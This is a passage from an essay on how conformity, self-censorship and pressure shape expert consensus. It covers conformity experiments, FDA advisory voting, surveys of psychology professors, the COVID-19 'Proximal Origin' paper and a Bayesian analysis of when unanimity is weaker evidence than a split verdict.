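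Asch also ran a version in which the participant heard the others' answers but wrote his own down in private. Errors fell by roughly two-thirds, to about 12.5 per cent, so about that share of the conformity depended on answering in front of the group. In those cases, participants were saying something they did not believe, much as Kuran describes. The rest may have come from people who thought the group had seen something they had missed. Asch found both kinds in his interviews. Some participants had concluded that the majority was right, and others had not wanted to spoil his results. In another version, one other student gave the correct answer, and errors fell to about a quarter of their usual level.

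The experiment is stronger evidence that people conform than it is of how much experts conform. The participants were students among strangers, the right answer was obvious, and nothing was at stake. Experts judging uncertain evidence have better reasons to defer to one another, and those who depend on their colleagues for work have more to lose by disagreeing. Conformity also varies with time and place. In 1996, Rod Bond and Peter Smith reviewed 133 such studies from 17 countries and found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s.

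Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) looked for pluralistic ignorance at Princeton University, where drinking was central to social life. They asked 132 students to rate, on an 11-point scale, how comfortable they felt with campus drinking habits and how comfortable the average student felt. The students rated themselves about 5.3 on average and the average student about 7.0. If they rated themselves honestly, they misjudged one another. But they may have understated their own comfort to look moderate to a psychologist, which would create a gap even if they understood each other perfectly.

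In another study, Prentice and Miller questioned students twice in one term. By the second time, the men's attitudes had moved towards the norm they mistakenly attributed to others, while the women's had not. If experts react as those men did, some doubters will come to believe the position they thought everyone else held, and a survey taken years later will find less private dissent than there once was. Gilbert expected group views to have a similar effect on members who might otherwise have pursued their doubts.

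Neither experiment explains why people who reject a norm would punish others for breaking it. Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy (2005) addressed this with a computer model in which a few simulated people sincerely supported a norm and the great majority privately opposed it. Each person decided whether to comply and whether to press others to comply. When everyone could see everyone else, the few believers never got the majority to comply. When people could see only their immediate neighbours, a single believer could be a large share of the people someone saw. Opponents then complied and began pressing their own neighbours to do the same, and the norm could spread through a population that disliked it. Even a few random ties between distant people made this less likely.

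A simulation can only show that people might enforce a view they privately doubt. In 2009, Willer and Macy, with Ko Kuwabara, found some support for this in experiments involving a wine tasting and an academic text. Participants who had conformed under pressure then publicly criticised a lone dissenter. The researchers argued that people do this to make their own agreement look sincere. So a scientist who attacks a colleague for doubting the consensus may doubt it herself, though most people who defend a view in public presumably hold it.

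### Drug advisers before and after 2007

Evidence on experts comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices. In difficult cases the agency consults committees of outside experts, who discuss the data in public and then vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) explains that members voted aloud, one after another, until the summer of 2007. Since then they have voted all at once, by raising their hands or pressing buttons, and have stated and explained their votes afterwards. The FDA said it was worried about "momentum", meaning that early votes could sway later ones.

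Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Committees voted unanimously on 48 per cent of the questions before the change in procedure and on 29 per cent after it.

These percentages do not show how many votes the early speakers changed, because a plainly good drug will win unanimous support under any procedure. Newham and Midjord built a statistical model in which each member weighs what the whole committee knows against her own private judgement, and votes yes if the result meets her standard of proof. They estimated the accuracy of the private judgements partly from simultaneous votes, in which nobody could follow anyone else, and used the order of the one-by-one votes to estimate how often members followed earlier voters. They concluded that about half the members were willing to vote against their own assessment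 if earlier votes pointed the other way. About 9 per cent of the one-by-one votes changed for this reason, or roughly one vote on a committee of average size. Temporary members were more inclined to follow than regular ones.

In this model, a member follows others because she treats their votes as information, as in a cascade. A member who had already decided but disliked being the only one to say no would often vote the same way, so researchers cannot use the model to tell the two motives apart. Members may also have been persuaded, because under the old procedure they gave their reasons as they voted. One former member told Newham and Midjord that there was about a 10 per cent chance that he would change his vote after hearing the others, but that he was as likely to move against the trend as with it.

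In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Chan and Markou offer a different explanation. They analysed 1,091 voting questions from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016 and found that unanimity fell after the reform from about 45 to 26 per cent, or from 45 to 32 per cent after adjusting for differences between the meetings. Discussions also became broader, as measured by the spread of meanings among the words in each transcript. Members directed more of their questions to one another, and speaking time became more equal. Chan and Markou think that members have less incentive to question colleagues beforehand when they expect to hear everyone's vote and reasons before casting their own.

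They estimate that the broader discussions account for a little over half of the fall in unanimity. The remainder is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which they take as a sign that herding is at best an incomplete explanation. But their estimate for the remainder is almost as large as their estimate for the effect of discussion, only less certain, so herding could still explain much of the fall. A run of harder cases after 2007 could also have produced both broader discussion and more disagreement.

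Saab reports in *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity*, a conference abstract, that FDA advisers have a desire to conform that can override their own judgement, and that good deliberation counteracts it. If that is right, herding and poor discussion are compatible explanations, because poor discussion leaves members more dependent on each other's votes.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found the opposite of what simple herding predicts. In meetings of the FDA's circulatory devices panel between 1997 and 2005, members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. The same was true of members who voted later, though the effect was weaker. However, the study includes only votes that had a minority, so it would have left out any vote in which everybody followed the first speaker.

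All the comparisons of votes before and after 2007 lack a control group, because the reform applied to every committee at once. The FDA was also tightening its rules on members' financial ties to drug companies, but both research teams allowed for those ties and still found that unanimity fell. The effect of changing the order of voting is harder to separate from the effect of replacing spoken votes with buttons. Members who voted aloud could qualify a "yes" as they gave it, and the FDA worried that such comments might alter the meaning of the question for those who had not yet voted. Members cannot qualify a vote cast by button, so some of the earlier unanimity may have come from people answering slightly different questions.

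To see whether the committees' advice got better or worse as unanimous votes became less common, Chan and Markou tracked the drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. Companies or regulators later withdrew 6 of 70 drugs from before the reform and 5 of 145 from after it. Among drugs that reached the market without a boxed warning, the strongest kind of safety warning on a US label, the FDA later added one to 14 of 43 from before the reform and 6 of 68 from after it. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan calls decisions by simultaneous vote "more than twice as effective". That claim rests on only eleven withdrawals, and the newer drugs had been on the market for less time. When he and Markou adjusted for this, the fall in boxed warnings remained, but the fall in withdrawals was no longer statistically significant.

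The fall in unanimity after the reform is good evidence that voting procedure affects how united experts appear, but it does not measure private dissent. Urfalino and Costa point out that the votes stayed public and that nobody seems to have seriously considered a secret ballot. The reform only kept members from knowing their colleagues' votes when they cast their own. A member who feared the patients in the audience, or a company that might employ her, had as much to fear after 2007 as before.

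### Psychologists and taboo conclusions

Researchers can ask experts what they hold back. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark and colleagues began in 2021 by interviewing 41 professors, then used the interviews to write a survey that 470 psychology professors answered.

The respondents rated how confident they were that each of ten taboo conclusions was true and how reluctant they would be to say so. The conclusions included claims about evolved differences between men and women and about political discrimination in the social sciences.

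For each of the ten conclusions, some professors were completely certain that it was true and others were completely certain that it was false. Those who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true also reported more self-censorship. Clark and colleagues warn that this pattern could distort what people take to be the scientific consensus. For example, suppose that 40 of 100 professors believe a claim and 60 reject it, and that half of the believers but four-fifths of the others are willing to speak. The public hears 20 voices for the claim and 48 against, so support appears to be 29 per cent instead of 40.

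Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring 'taboo' beliefs, survey finds* (2024) reports that respondents feared abuse, ostracism and disciplinary action, among other things. Professors with tenure, who are very hard to dismiss, reported as much self-censorship and fear of the consequences, including dismissal, as those without it. Either they overestimate the danger, or they care most about losses that tenure doesn't prevent, such as losing the goodwill of colleagues.

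Yet most of the professors did not want to punish anyone. According to a summary by the psychologist Stewart-Williams, most supported research on taboo topics and felt contempt for people who try to censor science for political reasons. That looks like pluralistic ignorance, in which most people are tolerant but each thinks the others are not. But the professors' fear could also be justified. If 5 per cent of a profession will start a petition against a colleague and the other 95 per cent privately deplore it but do nothing, speaking is dangerous even though nearly everyone is tolerant. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the professors' guesses about how many colleagues favour punishment with the true number, and find out how often people who speak are punished.

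The survey was also voluntary, and professors who feel silenced may have been more likely to respond. Nobody checked respondents' answers about self-censorship against what they teach or publish. A belief is not more likely to be true because people are afraid to voice it. Clark and colleagues chose conclusions because they were taboo, so the results cannot show how much psychologists hold back on ordinary questions, let alone how much physicists or engineers do.

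### Silence meant to protect others

Fear for oneself is only one reason to keep an opinion private. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark et al., 2023) examines attempts to keep scientific ideas from an audience for reasons other than poor quality. It concludes that scientists are often behind these attempts, and that their main motives are to protect themselves, to be kind to fellow scholars and to prevent harm to social groups. For example, a supervisor may steer a student away from a topic that could end her career, or a reviewer may reject a sound paper because he thinks bigots will quote it.

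The article is a perspective that draws on earlier research and proposes further studies, but does not measure how common each motive is. People also tend to describe their own motives favorably, so a scientist who fears her colleagues may prefer to say she is protecting the public. Still, Crow's fear that readers would lose confidence in the 1956 radiation panel's estimates fits the description.

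This motive complicates the threshold model. A researcher who keeps quiet out of fear should become more willing to speak as others do, but one who thinks voicing her doubt would do harm may not, since each additional voice could make the harm worse. She might admit the doubt in an anonymous survey, where it would have no consequences for her and alarm nobody, and still refuse to publish it even if her job were safe.

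## Suppressed doubt or changed mind: the COVID-19 origin papers

Outsiders can seldom check what researchers privately thought before they published a paper. An unusually full record exists for *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, a short paper that *Nature Medicine* published on 17 March 2020 about the virus that causes COVID-19. In it, Andersen, Rambaut and colleagues (2020) wrote that they did not believe "that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Six weeks earlier the lead author, Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research in California, had told two of his co-authors that an escape from a laboratory was "so friggin' likely to have happened". Critics conclude that the researchers expressed confidence they did not have. The researchers answer that new evidence changed their minds.

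The dispute is about how the authors reported their opinion, and settling it would not show where the virus came from. In June 2025 the World Health Organization judged that the weight of the evidence favoured an animal origin but kept every hypothesis open, as Cumhuriyet's *Covid'in kökeni tartışmasında yeni belgeler* (2026) reports. American intelligence agencies were still split in January 2025, when the CIA, with low confidence, joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in leaning towards a laboratory origin. Several other agencies leaned towards natural exposure.

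### From the first suspicion to the published text

Two features of the virus caught Andersen's attention. Part of its spike protein, which attaches to cells, fitted the human receptor well. The spike also had a furin cleavage site, where an enzyme cuts the protein, which helps the virus infect cells. No close relative of the virus known at the time had one.

The virus could have come from a laboratory in several ways. Scientists could have deliberately altered its genome, or it could have adapted during passage, the repeated growing of a virus in cells or animals. A worker could also have caught an unaltered bat virus that the laboratory had collected.

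On 31 January 2020 Andersen emailed Anthony Fauci, who directed the US government's institute for infectious diseases, that some features of the genome "(potentially) look engineered". He added that he and his colleagues had more analysis to do and their opinions could still change. The next day Fauci, Francis Collins of the National Institutes of Health and at least eleven other scientists joined a conference call, according to a memo that the US House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2023) wrote for its hearing on the paper.

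Andersen, Andrew Rambaut and Edward Holmes exchanged messages on the workplace chat service Slack before and after the call. The House subcommittee obtained and released the messages in 2023, and U.S. Right to Know (2023), an American campaign group, posted a copy. Andersen was plainly thinking aloud on the morning of 2 February. He wrote that accidental escape was "in fact highly likely", then about two hours later that natural selection and accidental release were both plausible and that the furin site moved him "slightly more towards accidental release".

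Rambaut's reply that morning is more awkward for the authors. He expected an uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. Since nobody had evidence of deliberate engineering, he suggested saying that they could not distinguish natural evolution from escape and were "content with ascribing it to natural processes". Andersen called this a very reasonable conclusion, although he hated "when politics is injected into science". Rambaut's reason for publicly accepting a natural origin was partly practical, but he also proposed telling readers that the authors could not distinguish it from an escape.

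Robert Garry, who joined the channel that day, also brought evidence to the discussion. He pointed out that bird flu viruses gain similar cleavage sites in poultry, and that some mouse coronaviruses and the human coronavirus HKU1 have them too. He wrote that he still did not know whether someone had manipulated the new virus. By 4 February the group had a draft that called engineering "largely incompatible with the data", according to U.S. Right to Know.

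The newsletter Public reports that on 6 February Andersen changed the channel's name from "project-wuhan_engineering" to "project-wuhan_pangolin". Researchers had found that some pangolins, scaly mammals that are smuggled into China, carried a coronavirus whose receptor-binding region closely resembled the one in SARS-CoV-2. That made it easier to believe that this part of the spike had evolved naturally. However, the pangolin viruses had no furin site.

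On 17 February the authors posted an early version online. They rejected the idea that the virus was a laboratory construct, but wrote that nobody could yet prove or disprove the other theories they discussed, which included passage. Jeremy Farrar ran the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, and had helped convene the conference call. The same day, he asked Andersen to call laboratory manipulation "improbable" instead of "unlikely", and Andersen agreed. The two words mean nearly the same thing, so the edit matters less than its critics suggest.

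*Nature* rejected the paper. One of its reviewers had written that new pangolin sequences would make a laboratory origin extremely unlikely. On 20 February Andersen told the editor that the reviewer was wrong, that none of the pangolin data helped refute a laboratory origin, and that scientists had to treat it as a serious theory. *Nature Medicine* accepted a revised version about two weeks later. This version kept the admission that nobody could prove or disprove the other theories, and added the sentence that no laboratory-based scenario was plausible.

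### How well the authors' reply fits the dates

In its *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), the House Oversight Committee accused Andersen and Garry of an "effort to skew scientific evidence" to suit Fauci's wish for a single narrative. The subcommittee's Republican majority pointed to how quickly the two had reversed their position. Andersen told its hearing in July 2023 that he had first hypothesized a laboratory origin and that trying to disprove it was "textbook science in action" (Grabien, *Scientist Who Warned Fauci About Covid Origins*). When a member asked what had changed within days of the call, Garry answered that "there was some new data that came" (Daily Caller News Foundation).

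The reply is fairly convincing for the first days of February. The pangolin data probably cannot explain the draft of 4 February, because the first pangolin preprint that the authors cite dates from 7 February, although they may have heard of the data earlier. Garry's comparisons could explain it. The draft also rejected engineering, while Andersen's strongest private remarks were about accidental escape, and he could have thought escape likely and engineering unlikely at the same time.

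Some of the evidence for the charge also looks worse in excerpt than in full. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes an email of 8 February in which Andersen wrote that the group's main work had been "focused on trying to disprove any type of lab theory". In the same sentence, he went on to say that the evidence was not conclusive enough for high confidence in any of the three main theories. The Los Angeles Times' *With final report on pandemic, House GOP fully embraces COVID conspiracy mongering* (2024) found a similar cut in the subcommittee's final report, which quoted Farrar's book as describing an earlier scientific paper as a manual for building the virus. Farrar had written that it looked like one "at first glance".

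The reply is much weaker for the two weeks after 20 February. By then Andersen had studied the pangolin data and told an editor that they did not refute a laboratory origin. "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" justifies its new sentence by stating that all the notable features of the virus had been observed "in related coronaviruses in nature". But it also reports that no bat or pangolin coronavirus sampled so far had the furin site, so for that feature "related" must mean more distant relatives such as HKU1, which Garry had raised on 2 February. The newest pangolin study it cites is a preprint dated 19 February, the day before Andersen's email.

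The published paper therefore contains no obvious new evidence that would move someone from "a serious theory" to "not plausible" in two weeks. The authors may have seen data that they did not cite, or thought harder about data they already had. They may also have wanted a firmer conclusion. An editor at *Nature* had relayed a reviewer's concern about whether the piece would feed conspiracy theories or quash them, and after that journal rejected it, the authors had a reason to sound decisive at the next. A wish to discourage conspiracy theories would also fit the paternalistic argument for masking.

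"The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" gave readers mixed signals about how confident its authors were. They wrote that their analyses "clearly show" that nobody had constructed or purposefully manipulated the virus, but also that more data "could swing the balance of evidence". Their statement that nobody could disprove the other theories is hard to reconcile with their statement that no laboratory theory was plausible. Reviewers at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health took from the paper only that the virus's features were "likely" natural.

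When the paper was published, Andersen made a stronger claim to journalists. Lab Manager's *COVID-19 Epidemic Has a Natural Origin, Scientists Say* quoted him as saying that "we can firmly determine that SARS-CoV-2 originated through natural processes". The paper does not support "firmly" for every laboratory scenario, because a genome can show signs of tampering but can hardly show whether a person caught an unaltered virus in a market or in a laboratory.

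### Doubts after publication

According to Public, Andersen still suspected in mid-April 2020 that the virus might have come from a laboratory. He had expressed similar doubts to *Nature* eight weeks earlier, so he had doubts both before and after the paper was published. This is the best evidence that he never believed the paper's strongest sentence as confidently as it was written.

On 21 July 2026, Rand Paul, a Republican senator who has long argued for a laboratory origin, released later messages. According to Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Gang of Four's Slack file*, the release has more than 1,100 pages and covers 30 April 2020 to June 2023.

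In *We Just Need to Re-Convince Ourselves It's Coincidence*, Pielke uses these messages to argue that the authors did not believe what they had written. He quotes Andersen writing on 12 May 2020, "I'm starting to worry about cell culture again". The word "again" partly helps Andersen, because it implies that the worry had gone away, if only briefly.

The fullest exchange took place on 11 June 2020, in messages that Senator Rand Paul's office has posted. Andersen had noticed that researchers had once inserted a furin site into the original SARS virus at the exact spot where SARS-CoV-2 has one. He wrote that the paper had been "pretty strong in saying 'there's no way'" and that he was now less confident of that. Two of its arguments had weakened. He and his co-authors had thought manipulation was difficult, but a laboratory had since built a system for engineering the new virus in under two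 weeks. They had also argued that sugar molecules around the furin site pointed to an animal host with an immune system, but Andersen now thought they had misunderstood what the sugars did.

In the same exchange he said he still believed the virus was natural and had been "highly skewed towards 'natural'" when the group wrote the paper. He made the remark privately, to people who knew what he had said at the time, so it is better evidence than his testimony three years later. But it does not justify the sentence about plausibility, because someone can lean heavily towards a natural origin and still think a laboratory accident is a serious possibility, which is what he told *Nature*.

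That evening Andersen put the odds of a natural origin at 70 to 30 and recorded Holmes's as 80 to 20, which Holmes soon raised to 90 to 10. A 30 per cent chance is plausible by any ordinary standard, so from that date at the latest Andersen privately disagreed with his paper's strongest sentence, though he still thought a natural origin more likely. He also mentioned that since writing the paper he had explained "over and over again" to scientists and policy makers why the virus was natural.

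Holmes had moved the other way, telling Andersen that he saw more evidence against a laboratory escape than when they wrote the paper. Pielke's claim about "the authors" therefore fits one of them much better than another. In a press release, Senator Rand Paul's office contrasted the odds with the paper's denial that anyone had manipulated the virus. But the two men did not say how much of the probability they gave to a laboratory origin was for manipulation, passage or simple escape, so the odds do not show how likely either thought manipulation was.

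In September 2021 journalists and online investigators published DEFUSE, a rejected 2018 grant proposal in which an American non-profit, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and others proposed inserting furin sites into bat coronaviruses. Holmes called it "very striking" that such a virus had appeared in Wuhan. Rambaut wrote that the group just needed "to re-convince ourselves it is coincidence", which sounds as if he had already chosen his conclusion, but a few minutes earlier he had written that they should say so if they found anything suspicious. He also advised the others to stay off email, or to "carefully curate some emails" for people who might request them under freedom of information law. This advice is evidence of a willingness to hide the discussion, but it does not show what anyone believed in March 2020, because none of the four seems to have known of the proposal then.

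At the 2023 hearing, Andersen testified that by the time the final version appeared, he no longer thought a cell-culture origin was plausible. None of his released messages are from the week of publication, so they can't disprove this. But they show that his doubts had returned within about a month of publication, which he left out of his testimony.

### The *Lancet* statement

On 19 February 2020, *The Lancet* published an open letter in which 27 scientists declared their support for Chinese colleagues fighting the outbreak and condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The signatories cited other people's genetic studies and offered no analysis of their own, and they could sign without having studied the virus.

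Peter Daszak drafted the statement. He was president of EcoHealth Alliance, the non-profit behind the DEFUSE proposal. EcoHealth had also passed US government money to the Wuhan institute for research on bat coronaviruses. The signatories declared no competing interests. Emails released through public-records requests in November 2020 show that Daszak did not want readers to trace the statement to any one organisation. He also suggested to Ralph Baric, an American coronavirus researcher who had worked with the Wuhan institute, that neither of them sign. Baric did not sign, but Daszak did. In June 2021 *The Lancet* published an addendum in which Daszak described his organisation's work in China.

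Daszak's undeclared interest is a good reason to give his signature less weight. It does not suggest that he privately disagreed with what he signed, because an expert can have a strong interest in a claim and still fully believe it, and he has continued to defend a natural origin.

Three signatories qualified their support in 2021. Bernard Roizman, a virologist in Chicago, said he had become convinced that someone careless had let the virus out of a laboratory. Charles Calisher, the first signatory, thought there were too many coincidences to ignore that theory. Peter Palese, a virologist in New York, called for a thorough investigation and said that disturbing information had surfaced since he signed. Palese was describing a change of mind, and no private messages from February 2020 have surfaced to show that he or the other two had doubts then. In July 2021, 24 of the 27 signatories published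 a second letter that again favoured a natural origin. Calisher signed it, but Roizman and Palese did not.

Farrar is a better candidate for suppressed doubt. On 4 February 2020 he told Fauci and Collins by email that he thought a laboratory origin and a natural origin were about equally likely. Fifteen days later the *Lancet* statement was published with his signature. He may have changed his mind in between, or he may have taken "conspiracy theories" to mean claims about a bioweapon, not a laboratory accident. The phrase was vague enough that people who disagreed about the possibility of an accident could sign the same statement.

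The paper and the statement carried 32 names between them, too few to show what virologists in general thought. Mills (2021), in *Manufacturing Consensus*, argues that the scientific consensus on a natural origin, which the public heard about for over a year, never existed. Andersen's messages of June 2020 slightly support this. He wrote that he was surprised that most scientists he talked to, including some who did similar experiments themselves, believed a connection to the laboratory was likely. He gave no names or numbers, and scientists who doubted a natural origin may have been keener than others to raise the subject with him.

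### Telling the two apart

The messages of 1 and 2 February received the most attention, but they are the least useful for deciding between suppressed doubt and a changed mind, because both accounts begin with authors who suspected a laboratory origin. A private remark favours suppression only if an author who was hiding a doubt would have been more likely to make it than one who changed his mind before publication. The two probabilities are about equal for "so friggin' likely". The email to *Nature* favours suppression, because someone who changed his mind in early February would hardly have written it, though someone who did so at the end of the month might have. The same reasoning gives five things to check in other cases.

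| What to check | Strengthens the case for suppressed doubt | Weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the remark | Close to publication, with similar remarks before and after | Only weeks before publication, or only years after |
| Claim it concerns | The same claim as in the published text | A neighbouring claim |
| Firmness | A considered judgement, with reasons | A guess that shifts within hours |
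| Evidence in between | Nothing new that bears on the claim | New data that the person cites at the time |
| Published wording | A flat claim | An open statement of the same doubt |

On 23 May 2020 Holmes wrote that a plan to collect and test huge numbers of animal viruses now looked like an unacceptable risk, but that he did not know how to say so "without encouraging the lab escape crowd". Andersen replied that this was why he had not said anything. The exchange is unusually clear evidence of self-censorship, but the opinion they withheld was about the safety of future research. Both men could hold it and still believe everything in their paper.

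Each check also applies to one person at a time. Most of the doubts recorded near publication are Andersen's. The fifth author, Ian Lipkin of Columbia University, approved the same sentence about plausibility, but he does not take part in the messages that Paul released, and nothing in the Slack files shows how confident he was of it.

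## Unanimity and minority reports: how much weight each carries

"Proximal Origin" had five authors, and all of them approved its sentence about laboratory scenarios. A reader in March 2020 could not know whether each had reached that judgement or some had gone along with the rest, because outsiders usually see only that the group agreed.

### Ten engineers and a dam

Suppose ten engineers each say whether a dam is safe, and all ten say it is. Each engineer is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the dam is safe, and their mistakes are independent. Each answer of "safe" is then four times as probable if the dam is safe as if it is unsafe (0.8/0.2), and the ten answers together are 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as probable. This number is the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' rule an outsider should multiply her earlier odds by it. If she started at even odds, she should now be almost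 certain that the dam is safe.

Suppose also that, whether or not the dam is safe, there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner has pressured all ten engineers into calling it safe whatever they think.

P(all ten say "safe" | safe) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.197

P(all ten say "safe" | unsafe) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.100

The ratio falls from a million to about 2, and the outsider who started at even odds should now be only 66 per cent confident that the dam is safe. Ten engineers under no pressure would all call a safe dam safe only about one time in nine, so when all ten do call it safe, pressure is the likelier explanation.

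If eight engineers say "safe" and two say "unsafe", the owner cannot have applied the kind of pressure that silences all dissent. The eight "safe" verdicts multiply the odds that the dam is safe by 4⁸, and the two "unsafe" verdicts divide them by 4², for a net factor of 4⁶, or about 4,100. So the split verdict is far better evidence that the dam is safe than the unanimous one.

This result depends heavily on how likely the pressure is and how completely it works. In the last two rows of the table, the pressure changes the answers of only some of the engineers who privately judge the dam unsafe.

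| Assumed pressure to say "safe" | Ratio if all ten say "safe" | Ratio if eight do and two do not |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1,000,000 | about 4,100 |
| 0.1% chance that it moves everyone | 108 | about 4,100 |
| 1% chance that it moves everyone | 12 | about 4,100 |
| 10% chance that it moves everyone | 2 | about 4,100 |
| 10% chance that it moves nine doubters in ten | 4 | 18 |
| 10% chance that it moves half the doubters | 217 | 24 |

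Even a small chance that pressure would make every doubter give in greatly weakens unanimity as evidence. Unanimity is stronger evidence than an eight-to-two split only if that chance is below about one in 38,000. But if each doubter has an even chance of resisting the pressure, unanimity is again the stronger evidence, because two dissents no longer prove that the other eight people were free to speak, and ten people are unlikely to all give in.

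The direction of the pressure matters too. If the owner wants to hear "safe" and all ten engineers say "unsafe", his pressure cannot explain their answer, so the ratio is still a million, but in favour of "unsafe".

A low ratio can occur even when no one is hiding a doubt. If all ten engineers relied on the same faulty survey of the foundations, they would all be sincerely wrong, and the arithmetic would be the same. Shared training may have had a similar effect on the 1956 radiation panel. Outsiders can sometimes narrow down the explanation by finding out how a group reached its verdict. For example, a unanimous vote by FDA advisers deserves more weight if they voted simultaneously than if they voted in turn.

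### Too many witnesses

Unanimous agreement can become weaker evidence as more experts are added. With a 10 per cent chance of total pressure, three engineers who agree give a ratio of about 5, ten give 2 and twenty give 1.1. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. From earlier experiments, they estimated that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. They assumed that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not.

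If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, confidence in his guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses, without reaching 95 per cent, and then falls. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, under which judges who unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime had to acquit him. They argue that the rule has a sound statistical basis. The Talmud passage they quote gives another reason, which is that the court had to wait a day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The rule may have worked as they describe, but the passage does not show that the rule's makers saw unanimity as a sign of bias.

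The failure rates are also assumptions, and the model treats a line-up as either fair or hopelessly biased. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that real biases come in degrees and that the result depends heavily on how common each degree is. They also give the example of a laboratory test for the origin of a Roman pot. If a faulty test still provides a little information, confidence falls at first but rises again as results accumulate. Confidence in engineers' agreement would follow the same pattern if they were under only partial pressure.

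### How dissent can support the view it rejects

Dellsén's argument about the 1956 panel concerned experts who agree on one claim but disagree about others. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén goes further and argues that a few experts rejecting the agreed claim itself can give a layperson more reason to believe it.

He imagines 100 experts and a layperson who already knows that at least 51 of them accept a theory. There is a 1 per cent chance of groupthink, in which nearly all the rest copy the majority. Otherwise, each of the remaining 49 judges independently, accepting the theory 90 per cent of the time if it is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. On these numbers, the theory gets the most support when 95 experts accept it. If all 100 accept it, it gets about as much support as if 86 did.

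The peak comes at 95 because that is roughly how many would accept a true theory if they judged freely (51 plus nine-tenths of 49). Dellsén also derives a general condition. Let T mean that the theory is true, G that there was groupthink, C that the experts agree with some dissent, and U that they agree unanimously. If free experts almost never reach either kind of agreement on a false theory, C supports T more than U does exactly when

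P(C | T and not G) / P(U | T and not G) > P(C | G) / P(U | G).

A layperson should prefer agreement with some dissent when dissent is more typical of free experts judging a true theory than of experts copying one another. In the dam example, where C is the eight-to-two split and G is total pressure, the left side is about 2.8 and the right side is zero.

The condition fails for claims that experts could hardly get wrong, and Dellsén exempts these. Experts who are free to dissent would still all agree that bacteria cause tuberculosis, so unanimity on that claim is not a sign of groupthink. A layperson therefore has to know how hard a question is before she can tell whether unanimity is suspicious, and she may have to rely on an expert to judge the difficulty.

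Dellsén considers two objections. The first is that his assumptions are unrealistic, and he replies that simplified models can still show which factors matter, as they do elsewhere in science. The second is that laypeople have evidence of their own, and he replies that the experts usually have that evidence too and can weigh it better. Both replies are reasonable defenses of the inequality, but neither shows how often real groups satisfy it.

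Paid dissent is a harder problem. Dellsén mentions the tobacco industry's strategy of promoting scientists who doubted the evidence, and he concludes that a few sceptics should make the consensus on climate change more credible. But if an industry can always find a few sceptics to promote, they will turn up whether or not the other scientists are copying one another. Their presence is then no evidence of free judgement and doesn't make the consensus more credible. Dissent would make it more credible if it came from people who had no sponsor and could have lost something by speaking.

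His main example also treats a share of papers as a share of scientists. He starts from a 2013 study in which 97.1 per cent of the abstracts that took a position on human-caused global warming endorsed it, and then speaks of 97 per cent of climate scientists. A scientist with private doubts may never write an abstract that expresses them.

### Who gets invited

Organisers can also produce agreement by choosing who takes part. Everyone on such a panel may believe its whole report, because the organisers did not invite people who would have disagreed. If they invite only people who have already endorsed a claim, the panel's endorsement adds nothing to those earlier statements.

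In *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity*, Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues (2024) argue that the panel was stacked for a statement on ending COVID-19 as a public health threat, which *Nature* published in 2022. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts rate draft statements over several rounds and see feedback on the group's answers between rounds. Four co-chairs picked a core group of 40, 29 of whom they already knew well, and the core group proposed the other panellists, for a total of 386.

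Kepp and colleagues searched for the panellists' names in campaigns to eliminate the virus, often called Zero-COVID. They found 14 of the 40 core members and 73 of the 367 panellists who had agreed to be named. Only two of the 73 had declared such an affiliation, although *Nature* asks authors to disclose unpaid membership of advocacy organisations.

The failure to declare is the best-supported part of the charge, though signing an open letter is not the same as joining an organisation. It is harder to establish that the panel was stacked. A fifth of a panel cannot decide a vote alone, and a scientist may have joined a campaign because the evidence persuaded her. The 35 per cent share in the core group matters more, since that group chose the other panel members. Kepp and colleagues say that elimination was a minority position among experts by 2021, which suggests that the panel over-represented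 it, but they cannot say how a panel with different members would have voted.

The critics have allegiances too. According to the declarations printed with *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity*, one of them had signed the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 open letter against lockdowns. A hostile post on the blog Respectful Insolence, *John Ioannidis attacks The BMJ as biased about COVID-19 in a preprint* (2024), called the accusation of bias ironic coming from the critics' side and denied that the panellists' views were radical. Neither point affects the count of undeclared affiliations, which anyone can check against the published lists.

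*A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat* counts it as a strength that agreement rose in every round and sometimes became unanimous. Agreement could have risen because the organisers improved the wording, or because panellists moved towards what they now knew was the majority view. First-round answers would be more useful to an outsider, because panellists gave them before seeing the group's results. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide for people who write consensus statements, asks them to discuss whether feedback biased the responses and how representative the panel was.

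### Approving a text without agreeing to it

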